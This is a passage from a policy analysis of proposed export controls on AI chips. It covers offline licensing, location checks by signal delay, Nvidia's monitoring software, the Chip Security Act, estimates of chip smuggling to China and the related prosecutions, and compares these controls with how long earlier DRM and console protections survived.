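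| Tamper-respondent enclosure | Protects other controls, may disable | Casing round the chip or server | Research |
| Location verification by signal delay | Reports | A secret key in the chip and outside servers | Nvidia's tool uses delay as one signal |
| Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence | Reports | Software on the customer's servers | Covers over 100,000 chips |
| On-site audits | Report | Inspectors | In use |
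| Intel On Demand | Unlocks paid features | Processor | On sale |

### Offline licensing

In 2024, CNAS and RAND each described offline licensing, in which a chip works only while it holds a valid, time-limited digital licence. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, then worked out the simplest version that a chipmaker could send to existing chips as a firmware update.

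A licence in this design is a small file, signed by the regulator, that contains a number of clock cycles (the ticks that pace a chip's work), the identity of one chip and a serial number. When the chip starts, it looks in its memory for a licence and checks that the signature is genuine, that the licence names this chip and that it has not been used before. The chip then records the serial number, adds the licensed cycles to a meter and runs normally while the meter counts down. At zero it stops and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it stays stopped and requests one.

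The design is "offline" because the chip never has to contact a server. Someone who keeps chips disconnected from the internet can send the chips' identity numbers to the regulator, by email if necessary, and load the licences that come back. For the owner, this is similar to Denuvo's 14-day check, except that they don't need a working connection on the day of the check.

The example licence in the paper allows 10¹⁵ cycles. A chip running at *f* cycles a second uses up an allowance of *A* cycles in

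*A*/*f*

seconds. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip when Petrie wrote, runs at up to about 1.7 to 2 billion cycles a second, so the example licence would last six or seven days. If a regulator stopped issuing licences, the chip would go on working until its current one ran out.

Shorter licences give the regulator quicker control, but a chip can use only a limited number of them. To stop owners from using a licence twice, Petrie suggests recording each one in fuses like those in the Xbox 360 and PlayStation 3, and guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of spare fuse bits. If each licence used one bit, a chip with a five-year life would need licences lasting about 18 days each if it had 100 spare bits, or about two months each if it had 30. In this design, a chip also loses the rest of its licence when it powers down, so on these assumptions the owner of the 100-bit chip could switch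 it off and on only 100 times. Petrie's alternative is for the chip to generate a fresh request each time it starts, which the regulator then signs. This removes the need for a record but makes the system more complicated.

Two hardware features are essential. The chip must refuse both firmware that its maker hasn't signed and older signed versions that lack the licensing code. It must also have memory that its owner cannot easily change, unless the chip asks for new permission each time it starts. Petrie inferred from Nvidia's public documentation that the H100 has both features, though it was unclear how much of the protected memory was free. Features of medium importance include a way for the chip to prove which firmware it runs, several meters that check one another, and casings that show tampering.

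Installing the update on chips that customers already own is harder than writing it. Petrie would prefer a legal requirement but otherwise suggests making the update a condition of the warranty or of easy approval for future purchases. These conditions would work like the blacklists on Blu-ray discs, which owners accepted because they wanted new films. Large companies that buy chips every year have a strong reason to comply, but an owner who expects to buy nothing more from Nvidia has much less.

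Petrie states that, without hardware changes, the system remains open to physical attack. Such attacks "might require expensive equipment" and could be hard to carry out reliably on thousands of chips. In the cost formula *F*/*N* + *c*, this is a claim that *c*, the cost for each further chip, would stay high. Petrie offers it as an initial judgement and did not test it on a chip.

The secrets held outside the chip matter as much. If the regulator's signing key leaked, anyone who had it could issue licences that looked genuine, and the chipmaker's signing key needs the same care. Petrie proposes requiring signatures from several regulators, perhaps two thirds of an approved group, so that one leaked key would not be enough to issue a licence. The consumer record is probably most relevant to this part of the design, since HDCP failed completely after a single master key leaked, and intruders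 took source code from Nvidia in 2022. Petrie also warns that a flawed firmware release stays a danger on every chip whose owner hasn't moved to a later one. Nvidia's mining limit failed similarly in March 2021, through a signed driver that the company could not take back.

### Licence, meter and throttle

O'Gara and colleagues divide any licensing scheme into three parts. The licence sets how much work the chip may do, the meter measures that work, and the throttle limits the chip when the licence runs out.

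The meter could measure many quantities, and most modern chips already track several. Clock cycles and energy use show only how hard a chip is working. The volume of data moving between chips is a better sign that someone is training a large model across many of them, and counts of particular arithmetic operations help identify the matrix multiplications that AI depends on. Petrie chose clock cycles because they are simple and the aim was only to switch chips on or off. Petrie thought this would probably be easier to build than Nvidia's mining limit, which had to tell one kind of work from another.

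The throttle can stop the chip or only slow it. The mining limit was a throttle with a crude meter and no licence, so owners could not apply for full speed. A licensing scheme gives owners a legitimate way to get an unrestricted product, similar to the Developer Mode that Microsoft sold to Xbox owners for $20.

Intel On Demand, a commercial licensing scheme of this kind, already lets buyers of some Intel server processors pay to unlock functions that are present in the chip but switched off. It shows that a chipmaker can sell processors with licensed features and manage the licences at scale. It is weaker evidence about how long such locks last, because the locked functions are extras. A customer who doesn't pay still has a working processor and can buy the extras, whereas a company that a regulator has refused cannot buy access.

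The RAND report also proposed the "fixed set", a group of chips that can exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside. A customer could then run AI models on a modest number of chips but could not join thousands of them to train a very large model. In a more flexible version, a regulator could raise or lower the number of other chips each chip may connect to. O'Gara and colleagues point out practical obstacles. Chips in large clusters fail regularly and need replacing, data centres mix equipment from several suppliers, and better methods of training across separate sites would make a limit on the size of one cluster less useful. They expect these methods to affect licensing and location checks less.

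### Protecting the hardware

O'Gara and colleagues treat the owner of an AI chip as a possible attacker, as Microsoft's team did with the Xbox One. They define four levels of protection. Hardware is tamper-proof if no relevant attacker has the ability and budget to alter it, and tamper-resistant if only some can afford to. Tamper-evident hardware lets an inspector detect interference quickly and cheaply but doesn't prevent it. Tamper-respondent hardware reacts to interference, for example by deleting a key the chip needs to start.

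The level a control needs depends on how adversarial the setting is. O'Gara and colleagues borrow three categories from the CNAS report. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and very much want to avoid discovery. In a covertly adversarial setting, they spend heavily but still want to stay hidden. In an openly adversarial setting, they spend very large sums and don't mind being discovered. Tamper-evident seals could be enough in the first two settings if inspectors can visit, because a regulator can't find out that a seal is broken without inspecting the chips.

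A stronger design puts the chip or a whole server inside an enclosure that detects intrusion, using a fine electrical mesh or radio waves that reflect differently if someone opens the case. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and two co-authors, 2025) proposes combining such an enclosure with a separate processor that monitors how the AI chip is used. Anyone could examine the processor's software, and its owners and regulators could agree on new rules for it after the sale.

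Nobody has shown that these enclosures work on AI chips at scale. According to O'Gara and colleagues, most research on tamper protection deals with smart cards and other small, low-power devices, while an AI chip draws hundreds of watts and needs constant cooling. Laboratory tools for examining and altering chips are also becoming cheaper and better, although the chips' growing complexity makes this work harder.

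False alarms are another problem. If each chip's enclosure gave a false alarm once in a hundred years on average, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 1,000 a year, or nearly three a day. If the enclosure responded by deleting a key, each false alarm would disable a working chip worth tens of thousands of dollars, whereas a control that only reported the event would cause an unnecessary phone call.

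Stronger controls take longer to deploy. Petrie, relying on the CNAS report, estimated that a sturdier hardware version of offline licensing was two to four years away. O'Gara and colleagues note that manufacturers are meanwhile producing growing numbers of chips without any control, and that these chips are harder to govern later. They therefore see particular value in methods that work on chips already sold, but those methods rely on the weaker software and firmware layers.

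### Finding a chip by signal delay

A location check can use the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A server at a known place sends the chip a random message, the chip signs it with a secret key that no other chip has, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200,000 kilometres a second. If the reply takes *t* seconds, the signal went there and back, so the chip can be no further away than

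200,000 × *t*/2

kilometres. A reply to a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds puts the chip within 400 kilometres. From Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, a reply over fibre would need at least 45 milliseconds. Several servers give several circles, and the chip must be where they overlap.

Real networks are slower than the formula implies, because cables don't run straight and traffic queues. A slow reply is therefore weak evidence of where the chip is, since it may be far away or on a congested line. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators treat an unclear result as if the chip were in a forbidden place, which would make the owner responsible for providing a good connection. They list three broad kinds of attack: manipulating the timing, interfering with the servers, and tampering with the chip. The scheme works only if owners cannot read the key inside their chips.

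*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, assessed whether such methods are practical and worth their cost. CSET puts their accuracy at about 20 miles at best, or about a third of a millisecond of round-trip delay, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is precise enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but not to show which of two neighbouring data centres a chip is in. For chips near a restricted border, O'Gara and colleagues suggest satellite signals, which would need antennas at the site.

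Even a perfect location check would not stop a customer in China from renting a chip that stays in Malaysia. The US Commerce Department issued rules against such remote access in November 2026. They require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

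Nvidia presented its monitoring software in December 2025 as optional for customers. The software reads data from the chips and cannot change how they run. The part that runs on customers' machines is open source, so customers can see what it collects. Nvidia also said that its chips contained no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors.

The company marketed it for purposes besides export control. Martin reports that in a May 2026 blog post, Nvidia offered it as a free way for customers to see all their chips in one place, monitor their condition and verify cryptographically that nobody had altered them. It estimates location from server data and the delay in the servers' communications, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

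Nvidia reportedly made monitoring a condition of official partner status for cloud companies in Southeast Asia (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). The 30 November rule then extended the requirement to every such company outside the United States, though Nvidia gave no start date. Monitoring had gone from voluntary to compulsory for these companies in less than a year, without a new law or any change to the chips.

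Nvidia can enforce the rule because these companies need more chips. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, which sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt the tool if that helped customers get approval. He also worried that the new American rules would slow down honest buyers and end up "vilifying an entire region". Unlike the data-centre clause of 2017, this rule gives Nvidia data to check. Nvidia also visits customers' sites after delivery to confirm that the chips are still there.

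The requirement does not affect anyone who has hidden chips from Nvidia. A chip that a smuggler has already moved won't be running the software, so the tool mainly helps identify registered chips that have gone missing. Nvidia's chief executive told the Senate Banking Committee that the tool helps detect and prevent smuggling but that "no company alone can stop smuggling" (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

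### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would turn part of this into law. The version introduced in May 2025 would have given the Commerce Department six months to require location verification on exported AI chips. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 0 for a looser version that allows a year after enactment. Rehman suspects that pressure from the chip industry lengthened the deadlines.

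The committee's text requires a mechanism that allows "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted a chip, as far as is practicable and with techniques that are feasible on the day the act becomes law. It would not oblige chipmakers to develop new techniques, and it sets no deadline for designs that are still years away. The requirement applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so it does not obviously cover chips already installed abroad that stay where they are.

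Under its text, the act also may not be read as requiring kill switches or geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area. The act is therefore about reporting. According to Newsroom America, the department could satisfy it with inspections, company statements or signals from the chips themselves. If the department chose inspections alone, there would be no software to circumvent.

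Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, objects that the text calls for "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice, as nuclear inspections are. The objection is fair for any inspection an owner can anticipate. The word "periodic" doesn't prevent the Commerce Department from making surprise visits, but it doesn't require them either.

Supporters then tried to add the act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The act came up as an amendment in the House in June 2026. The House passed its version of the bill on 22 July (Ripon Advance, *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026), and the Senate's version also dates from July. In mid-November the act was still one of three chip bills that senators were considering adding to the defence bill.

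Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to all three bills on 3 December. According to Faisal, Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, and House and Senate leaders had already accepted it. Of the other two bills, one would stop sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the second would restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. As of 5 December, Congress had not published the final text of the defence bill or voted on it. If the defence bill becomes law that month with the committee's deadline unchanged, exporters would have to comply by December 2027.

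### The H20 and the dispute over kill switches

Supporters of the act base their case on smuggling. Huang told senators at the 3 December hearing that computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Senator Elizabeth Warren wanted every chip that leaves the country tagged "so we can tell what country it goes to" (Faisal). O'Gara and colleagues argued in 2025 that good tracking could also spare honest buyers from broader restrictions, because if Washington could not tell where chips went, it might extend its controls to third countries through which smugglers worked. The November 2026 licensing rules for five such countries did roughly that, although they were also aimed at remote access.

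Nvidia has objected most strongly to shutting chips down remotely. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, published a post called *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He argued that a built-in way to disable a chip would help hackers and hostile governments, because nobody can guarantee that only the right people will use it. His example was the Clipper chip, which the US government promoted from 1993 for encrypting telephone calls while keeping a copy of every chip's key. A researcher published a flaw in it the following year, and the government eventually abandoned it. Reber also rejected the comparison between a kill switch and the feature that lets owners find or wipe a lost phone, because the owner controls that feature.

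Reber was responding to Beijing as well as Congress. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a slower AI chip designed to comply with American export rules. Washington had said weeks earlier that sales of the chip could resume. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features but offered no public evidence that the H20 had any. Nvidia denied the allegation. Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the chip, and in late August The Information reported that Nvidia had told suppliers to stop work on it.

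The regulator acted while the American bill was pending and China was already promoting its own chips, so the events fit two explanations. Opponents of the act can say that merely proposing a tracking requirement cost an American company sales of a chip that had no tracking. Supporters can reply that China would have found another reason.

The warning about new weaknesses is a much stronger argument against controls that disable chips than against controls that only report on them. A remote way to stop thousands of chips would be an attractive target, and Petrie's advice about splitting the signing key shows that proponents take the danger seriously. But Nvidia's chips already accept only firmware signed by Nvidia, so anyone who stole that signing key could do great damage without any new law. Software that only reads data adds less risk, but it raises a privacy concern because its reports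 reveal where a company keeps its machines. O'Gara and colleagues warn that regulators with too much information and too much power to restrict chips could hinder legitimate business.

Bloomberg called the November 2026 announcement a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls, according to Stanciuc. Nvidia staff had already gone further in their private assurance to Representative Foster than the company had in public (Newsroom America). Nvidia has not announced any tool that would shut down a customer's chips.

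### How long the designers expect their controls to hold

The designers say much more about how soon they could deploy a control than about how long it would last. Petrie estimates three months for a first working version of offline licensing, six for a more robust one and about twelve for deployment in the best case, but doesn't estimate how long it would survive circumvention. O'Gara and colleagues don't estimate this for licensing, location checks or enclosures either. They ask for strong evidence that circumvention would be costly enough, and list the security of the existing components as an open research question because engineers designed those components to resist other attackers.

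This is partly because the designers think in terms of attackers' budgets. As O'Gara and colleagues define the terms, the same casing can be tamper-proof against one set of attackers and only tamper-resistant against another. Anyone estimating survival in years would have to specify who was attacking and how many chips they needed to unlock to make the effort worthwhile. Petrie asked for outside researchers to attack the design before anyone relied on it, since a chipmaker might care more about keeping costs low and customers happy than about security. A public test would produce the first direct evidence on how long such a control survives.

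## Who would try to defeat controls on AI chips

No AI chip on sale needs a regulator's permission to run, so nobody has yet had a reason to attack a control of that kind. Smuggling is the best available measure of how hard people would try. Since autumn 2022 the United States has required a licence to export Nvidia's best AI chips to China, but smugglers have taken them there despite penalties of up to 20 years in prison per violation. This is good evidence of motive and money but weaker evidence of technical skill, because smuggled chips have worked normally on arrival and the smugglers' main problems have been paperwork and transport.

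### How many chips reach China

Smuggling grew faster than analysts had expected. CNAS (2023) forecast that Chinese-linked buyers could obtain thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year if they tried. Gregory Allen wrote in testimony to a House committee that the first large operations began in early 2024, a few months after Washington tightened its rules. Journalists from The Information interviewed members of eight smuggling networks that year, and each network had evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. Extrapolating from known cases, CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips made up about 10% of the AI training compute China acquired that year, with a range of 1% to 40%.

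The newest estimate, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips to China by the end of 2025 (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of the country's AI computing power. These figures aren't directly comparable with CNAS's because they measure computing power, and newer chips count for more than one H100 each. In actual chips, Epoch AI estimates a 2024 total of 169,000, not far from CNAS's median.

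Epoch AI, a research group, estimated the same quantity in two ways. It started with chips leaving the legal supply chain, and collected every case that prosecutors or journalists had made public. It then allowed for false allegations, for chips that never arrived and for cases nobody had detected. If *A* is the amount alleged, *r* the share of it that really reached China and *q* the share of all smuggling that becomes public, the total is

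*A* × *r*/*q*.

The allegations add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. If half of those arrived and a quarter of smuggling becomes public, the total smuggled is about 560,000. The total is 1.4 million if only a tenth becomes public, and 176,000 if four fifths does. Epoch AI's full simulation gave a similar range, from 180,000 to 1.6 million. Its central guess that a quarter becomes public rests partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, since nobody has measured the rate for chips.

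Almost nine tenths of the alleged total comes from two cases, the Super Micro prosecution described below and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has proved that the other 50,000 went to China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did.

Epoch AI's other method multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sold, using journalists' interviews with sellers. It gave a median of about 700,000, compared with 530,000 from the first method. The two estimates support each other less than they would if they were independent, because five cases appear in both sets of evidence and the dealer figures rely on CNAS's earlier model. Still, even the low end of the combined range is a very large amount of hardware to move in secret.

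### The American prosecutions

The largest case concerns servers made by Super Micro, an American company that is not a defendant. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a co-founder, a manager in Taiwan and a broker had a Southeast Asian company buy about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million of them allegedly went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. The broker, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). The manager remains at large.

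According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Houston businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company pleaded guilty to exporting or trying to export at least $160 million of chips. The scheme needed little of Hsu's own money. The Wire China traced a $1.5 million payment that Hsu's company received in January 2025. Two days later, Hsu paid the same sum to Lenovo as the deposit on a $55.6 million order for 2,400 chips.

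The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) reports that the FBI accuses Greg Lui of selling to the Chinese government itself. CNA's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling of US$300 million* (2026) dates the alleged exports to 2023 and 2024.

Some smuggling attempts failed. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes an alleged order by three defendants for 750 servers worth $170 million, which collapsed because of a supplier's compliance checks. One of the three allegedly called the business "lucrative", with millions to be made on each order.

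| Case | Alleged size | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro servers | $2.5 billion bought, at least $510 million diverted | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one defendant at large |
| Greg Lui, California | More than $300 million | Arrest in October 2026 |
| Server order through Thailand, three defendants | $170 million order, not completed | Charges in March 2026 |
| Alan Hao Hsu, Houston | At least $160 million, including attempts | Guilty pleas by Hsu and the company, two other people charged |
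| Los Angeles exporters | Tens of millions of dollars | One guilty plea, apparently followed by a sentence of a year and a day |
| Front company in Tampa, Florida | 400 older chips exported, two more shipments stopped | Four arrests in November 2025 |

*Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026) reports the one-year sentence in the table, which is far below the 20-year maximum that the Department of Justice cited when it announced arrests in Los Angeles in August 2025. Prosecutors in Taiwan also indicted nine people in August 2026 and allege that 74 of 130 servers with newer Nvidia chips reached China, according to EconoTimes.

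The Super Micro case also tested on-site inspection, a reporting control already in use. Prosecutors allege that it failed in August 2025, when the manufacturer's own auditors counted 2,107 servers at a buyer's premises but were looking at non-working replicas, and that the real machines had already gone to China. Sun allegedly helped prepare the same deception for a Commerce Department officer that December. Prosecutors brought charges three months later, so the second deception didn't work for long.

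### A repair trade for banned chips

Restricted chips need maintenance once they arrive in China. Nvidia can't legally repair or replace them there, but local firms repair them openly, since buying, selling and repairing them is legal in China. *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (BNN Bloomberg, July 2025), a Reuters report, said about a dozen companies offered the service. One had repaired gaming cards for 15 years before it started on AI chips in late 2024. It could soon handle 500 a month and had a test room for 256 servers. Another could handle 200 a month.

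The larger firm charged between $1,400 and $2,800 per repair. Industry sources told Reuters that an Nvidia chip generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair, depending on use and maintenance. At that rate, the two firms' combined capacity of 8,400 repairs a year would be enough to maintain roughly 17,000 to 42,000 chips. This is only a rough check on the smuggling estimates, because it leaves out the other ten or so firms, and some of the A100s the two firms fix will have entered China legally before the ban. But a stock that large serviced by two small companies is hard to reconcile with the lowest estimates, such as the 10,000 chips at the bottom of CNAS's range for 2024.

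The firms test software, diagnose faults and replace parts. None of this involves defeating a security feature, and the Reuters report is not evidence that they could. It does show that an owner can keep AI chips running for years without the manufacturer's help, which affects how effective a threat to withdraw that help would be.

### Hobbyists and researchers

People who break console security for curiosity or reputation would find AI chips an attractive target, and they would need only one working chip. Few of them own one, because the chips are expensive and need a suitable server and a lot of power. Those in Hsu's order cost over $23,000 each, compared with a few hundred dollars for a console. Prices fall as data centres replace old models, so cost becomes less of an obstacle over time.

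Hobbyists would also gain little that they can't get legally. They can run whatever software they like on a gaming card, and in most countries they can rent an AI chip by the hour. They therefore mostly lack the motive that Steil found behind many console breaks, the wish to run Linux or home-made programs. They might have that motive if a control locked honest owners out of their own machines.

University researchers have more access and a professional reason to publish. They have already published attacks on the security features of server processors, and some of these attacks need physical access to the machine. Researchers usually warn the manufacturer before publishing, so their work is as likely to lead to a repair as to a general way to defeat the control. The legal risk to both groups comes mainly from section 1201, and it is uncertain whether that section applies to a chip control.

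### Smugglers and resellers

Commercial resellers have the clearest motive, because the price difference is their income. Epoch AI lists one reseller's roughly 2,000 chips as costing about $50 million from the manufacturer and selling for $103 million in China. Another reseller bought 4,800 chips for $180 million and sold them for $230 million. The markups were about $26,500 and $10,400 a chip. Microsoft designed the Xbox One so that a hack would cost its user more than about $600, and these markups are 17 to 44 times that. Resellers also have to pay for shipping and middlemen and they risk arrest, so they could not spend the whole markup on defeating a control.

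Such a business can spread the one-time cost of defeating a control over many chips. In the cost formula *F*/*N* + *c*, a one-time cost of $10 million spread over 2,000 chips comes to $5,000 each, which either dealer could have absorbed. A control would deter them only if *c*, the cost for each further chip, was also high, or if they couldn't find anyone able to do the work.

A reseller's customers need the chips to run together, even though the reseller doesn't. The chips have to pass a buyer's tests and keep working afterwards, or the buyer won't buy again. Mining-software companies faced similar but milder pressure, because a miner whose card crashed could switch to a rival's program the same day.

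Brokers and exporters in the United States face prison, as the table shows, while a dealer in Shenzhen breaks no Chinese law. Most sellers of an unlocking service for AI chips would presumably work where the dealers and repair firms already do. American courts have had trouble reaching even voices38, a lone game cracker whom Denuvo couldn't identify.

### Large companies and states

One unlocked chip is of little use to a company or state that trains large AI models, except perhaps to study, because training takes thousands of chips working on the same task for weeks. A bypass therefore has to be far more reliable than console owners needed. If a bypass made each chip fail once in 1,000 days, a hobbyist with one chip would barely notice, but an operator of 10,000 chips would see ten failures a day. Because training jobs run across many chips in step, each failure could interrupt the rest.

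A large operator can pay for that reliability. Reuters found in 2025 that a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips cost about $418,000 in China. At that price, a cluster of 10,000 chips would cost more than $500 million, and spending $20 million on engineers would add about 4%. An individual console owner could not hire a team and relied on hobbyists who gave their work away.

In other ways, though, a large operator is more exposed than someone with a console in the living room:

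- It relies on its supplier for replacement parts, new drivers and the next generation of chips. An Nvidia spokesperson told Gerut that the company provides no service or support for diverted systems, and called diversion "a recipe for failure".
- There are few such operators and they are easy to see. One order for $120 million was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit from Nvidia's staff, according to Epoch AI. Microsoft, by comparison, had to find modified consoles among 20 million Xbox Live members.

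Nvidia has an interest in describing diverted chips as useless, and the repair trade suggests that it exaggerates. Dependence on Nvidia also restrains a company only if it still has supply to lose. A cloud company in Malaysia that buys new chips every year has a strong reason to follow the rules. A Chinese buyer already cut off from Nvidia's best chips has much less reason to do so, though it may still hope to buy the slower ones that Washington allows.

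Legal punishment has a similar limit. In November 2026 a Brooklyn jury convicted Huawei, the Chinese technology company, and three affiliates on 10 of 12 counts, including bank fraud and conspiracy to steal trade secrets. The jury acquitted Huawei of racketeering and obstruction, and the company plans to appeal (Frank, 2026, *Huawei convicted in US as Chinese tech giant emerges as Nvidia rival*). The case did not involve chip controls, but it indicates what a large company risks. It first drew worldwide attention in 2018, and by the verdict eight years later, Huawei had become China's main alternative to Nvidia.

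States have the least to fear from a court. China's government and military have issued tenders for banned Nvidia chips, according to the Reuters report, but easier options could hold a state back from attacking the chips' controls. Smuggling has worked, and until Washington's new rules in November 2026, Chinese companies could generally rent chips in other countries lawfully. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation which found that some Chinese-owned firms in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia. While such routes stay open, a state has little reason to pay for an attack on the chip itself. If tracking and licensing closed them, the money now spent on them would be available for such attacks, so the low interest in chip security features to date is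 a poor guide to what would follow.

### Defeats that stay secret

Unlike a hobbyist, a company or state would be worse off if it announced that it was the first to break a control. The announcement would let the chipmaker start working on a fix, invite prosecution or sanctions, and give competitors the method. Even businesses whose customers had to know that a bypass existed, such as SlySoft and NiceHash, kept the details secret.

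The DRM record contains one probable example. By Chen's account, a laboratory group got past the Xbox One's security years before anyone did so in public. Counting that private success cuts the console's survival time from 148 months to at most 71.

Smuggling cases suggest how long a secret of this kind can last. The Super Micro scheme allegedly began around October 2023, and prosecutors brought charges about 29 months later, in March 2026. Lui was arrested about two years after the last alleged export. Guilty pleas in the Houston scheme came sooner, five months after it ended. These operations involved brokers, shippers, warehouses and false documents, any of which could have exposed them, but a laboratory team working for one employer would leave fewer traces.

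Public dates of defeat would therefore overstate how long a control had survived, most of all against the attackers that governments worry about most. But a secret defeat doesn't spread, so it doesn't become a general defeat, and a smuggler without a state's help gains nothing from it. Using it on thousands of chips would also create other evidence, such as missing location reports, gaps in inventories, or AI models that their developer should not have had the chips to train. A regulator might learn from this evidence that something had failed, but not what or when.

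### What AI tools change

Finding a software flaw used to require scarce experts, and in Denuvo's best years nearly all the opposition came from two people. AI models have made that scarcity less of a constraint. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded that year by mid-November, more than double the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, but because that share has held steady, the number they exploit has also roughly doubled. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year.

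Costs have fallen as well. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how one of Anthropic's models and a single researcher found a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures, in 60 hours for about $100,000. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding it. The designers withdrew the proposal the next day, before anyone had relied on it.

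By making discovery cheaper, AI tools reduce *F* for every attacker, but they make the most difference to those who were short of money or skill. A state that already employed good engineers can work faster, while a reseller or hobbyist can find a circumvention they could not have found before. AI tools reduce *c* much less when each chip needs physical work.

Defenders can use the same models, and they can see the source code before release. Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced in October 2026 that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, work that once took experts years. A chipmaker could check its firmware this way before shipping any chips. Fixing flaws after release is slower. VulnCheck's review of Anthropic's public list of AI-found flaws, reported by Infosecurity Magazine in November 2026, counted 217 as fixed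 and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers. An AI chipmaker has fewer products to fix and far more money than most of those maintainers, but its updates would still have to reach chips whose owners might not want them.

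## How long controls on AI chips would last: a comparison and an estimate

Nobody has publicly attacked a disabling control on an AI chip, because no chipmaker sells one. An estimate of how long such a control would last has to be based on how long controls on discs, games, consoles and graphics cards lasted, then adjusted for attackers with more money and more reason to keep a break secret. The table compares the main cases, with times measured from release. "Same time" means that people without special skill could use the first break immediately.

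| Case | Layer of the check | First break | General defeat | Who did it | Motive | Renewal | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVDs (CSS), 1996 | Players, with shared keys | About 3 years | Weeks later | Hobbyists | Linux playback, copying | Impractical | Never restored, but makers kept paying for licences |
| HDCP video cable, 2000 | Chips in players and televisions | 1 year on paper, 10 in practice | None recorded | Researchers, then someone unknown | Research, then unknown | Impossible | Stayed in use |
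| Blu-ray and HD DVD (AACS), 2006 | Players, often software | 8 months | 10 months | Hobbyists, then SlySoft | Copying films | New keys, good for 0 to 6½ months | New keys still coming in 2022 |
| Sony BMG's XCP discs, 2005 | Software on the buyer's computer | Not dated | Not dated | Not dated | Not dated | None | Recalled within 11 months |
| Spore, 2008 | Application and online activation | 4 days before release | Same time | Piracy group | Free copies | None | Limit loosened after 12 days |
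| Denuvo, single games, 2014–2022 | Application and online activation | Median 5 months | Same time | A few crackers | Free games, reputation | New versions | Publishers often removed it |
| Denuvo, one method for many games | Application and online activation | 11 years | 4 months later | MKDev, then DenuvOwO | Free games | Updates, 14-day checks | Still on sale |
| iPhone, 2007 | Signed start-up and programs | 11 days | Not dated | Hobbyists | Homebrew, other phone networks | Updates, new models | Apple kept the restriction |
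| PlayStation 3, 2006 | Signed firmware, hypervisor, fuses | 3 years 2 months, partial | 3 years 9 months | A hobbyist, then a company | Homebrew, piracy | One update, soon overtaken | Probably beyond repair |
| PlayStation 4, 2013 | Signed firmware | 25 months | 2016, disputed | Hobbyists | Linux | Updates | Open only on old firmware |
| Nintendo Switch, 2017 | Start-up code in the processor | 13 months | Not dated | Researchers | Research | New consoles only | Early consoles stay open |
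| Xbox One, 2013 | Start-up code in the processor | 148 months, perhaps under 71 in private | None | A laboratory group, then one researcher | The challenge | Impossible on the 2013 model | Open on the 2013 model, with soldering |
| Nvidia mining limit, version 1, 2021 | Driver, firmware and chip | 18 days | Same time | Nvidia, by accident | Mining income | New card models | Replaced by version 2 |
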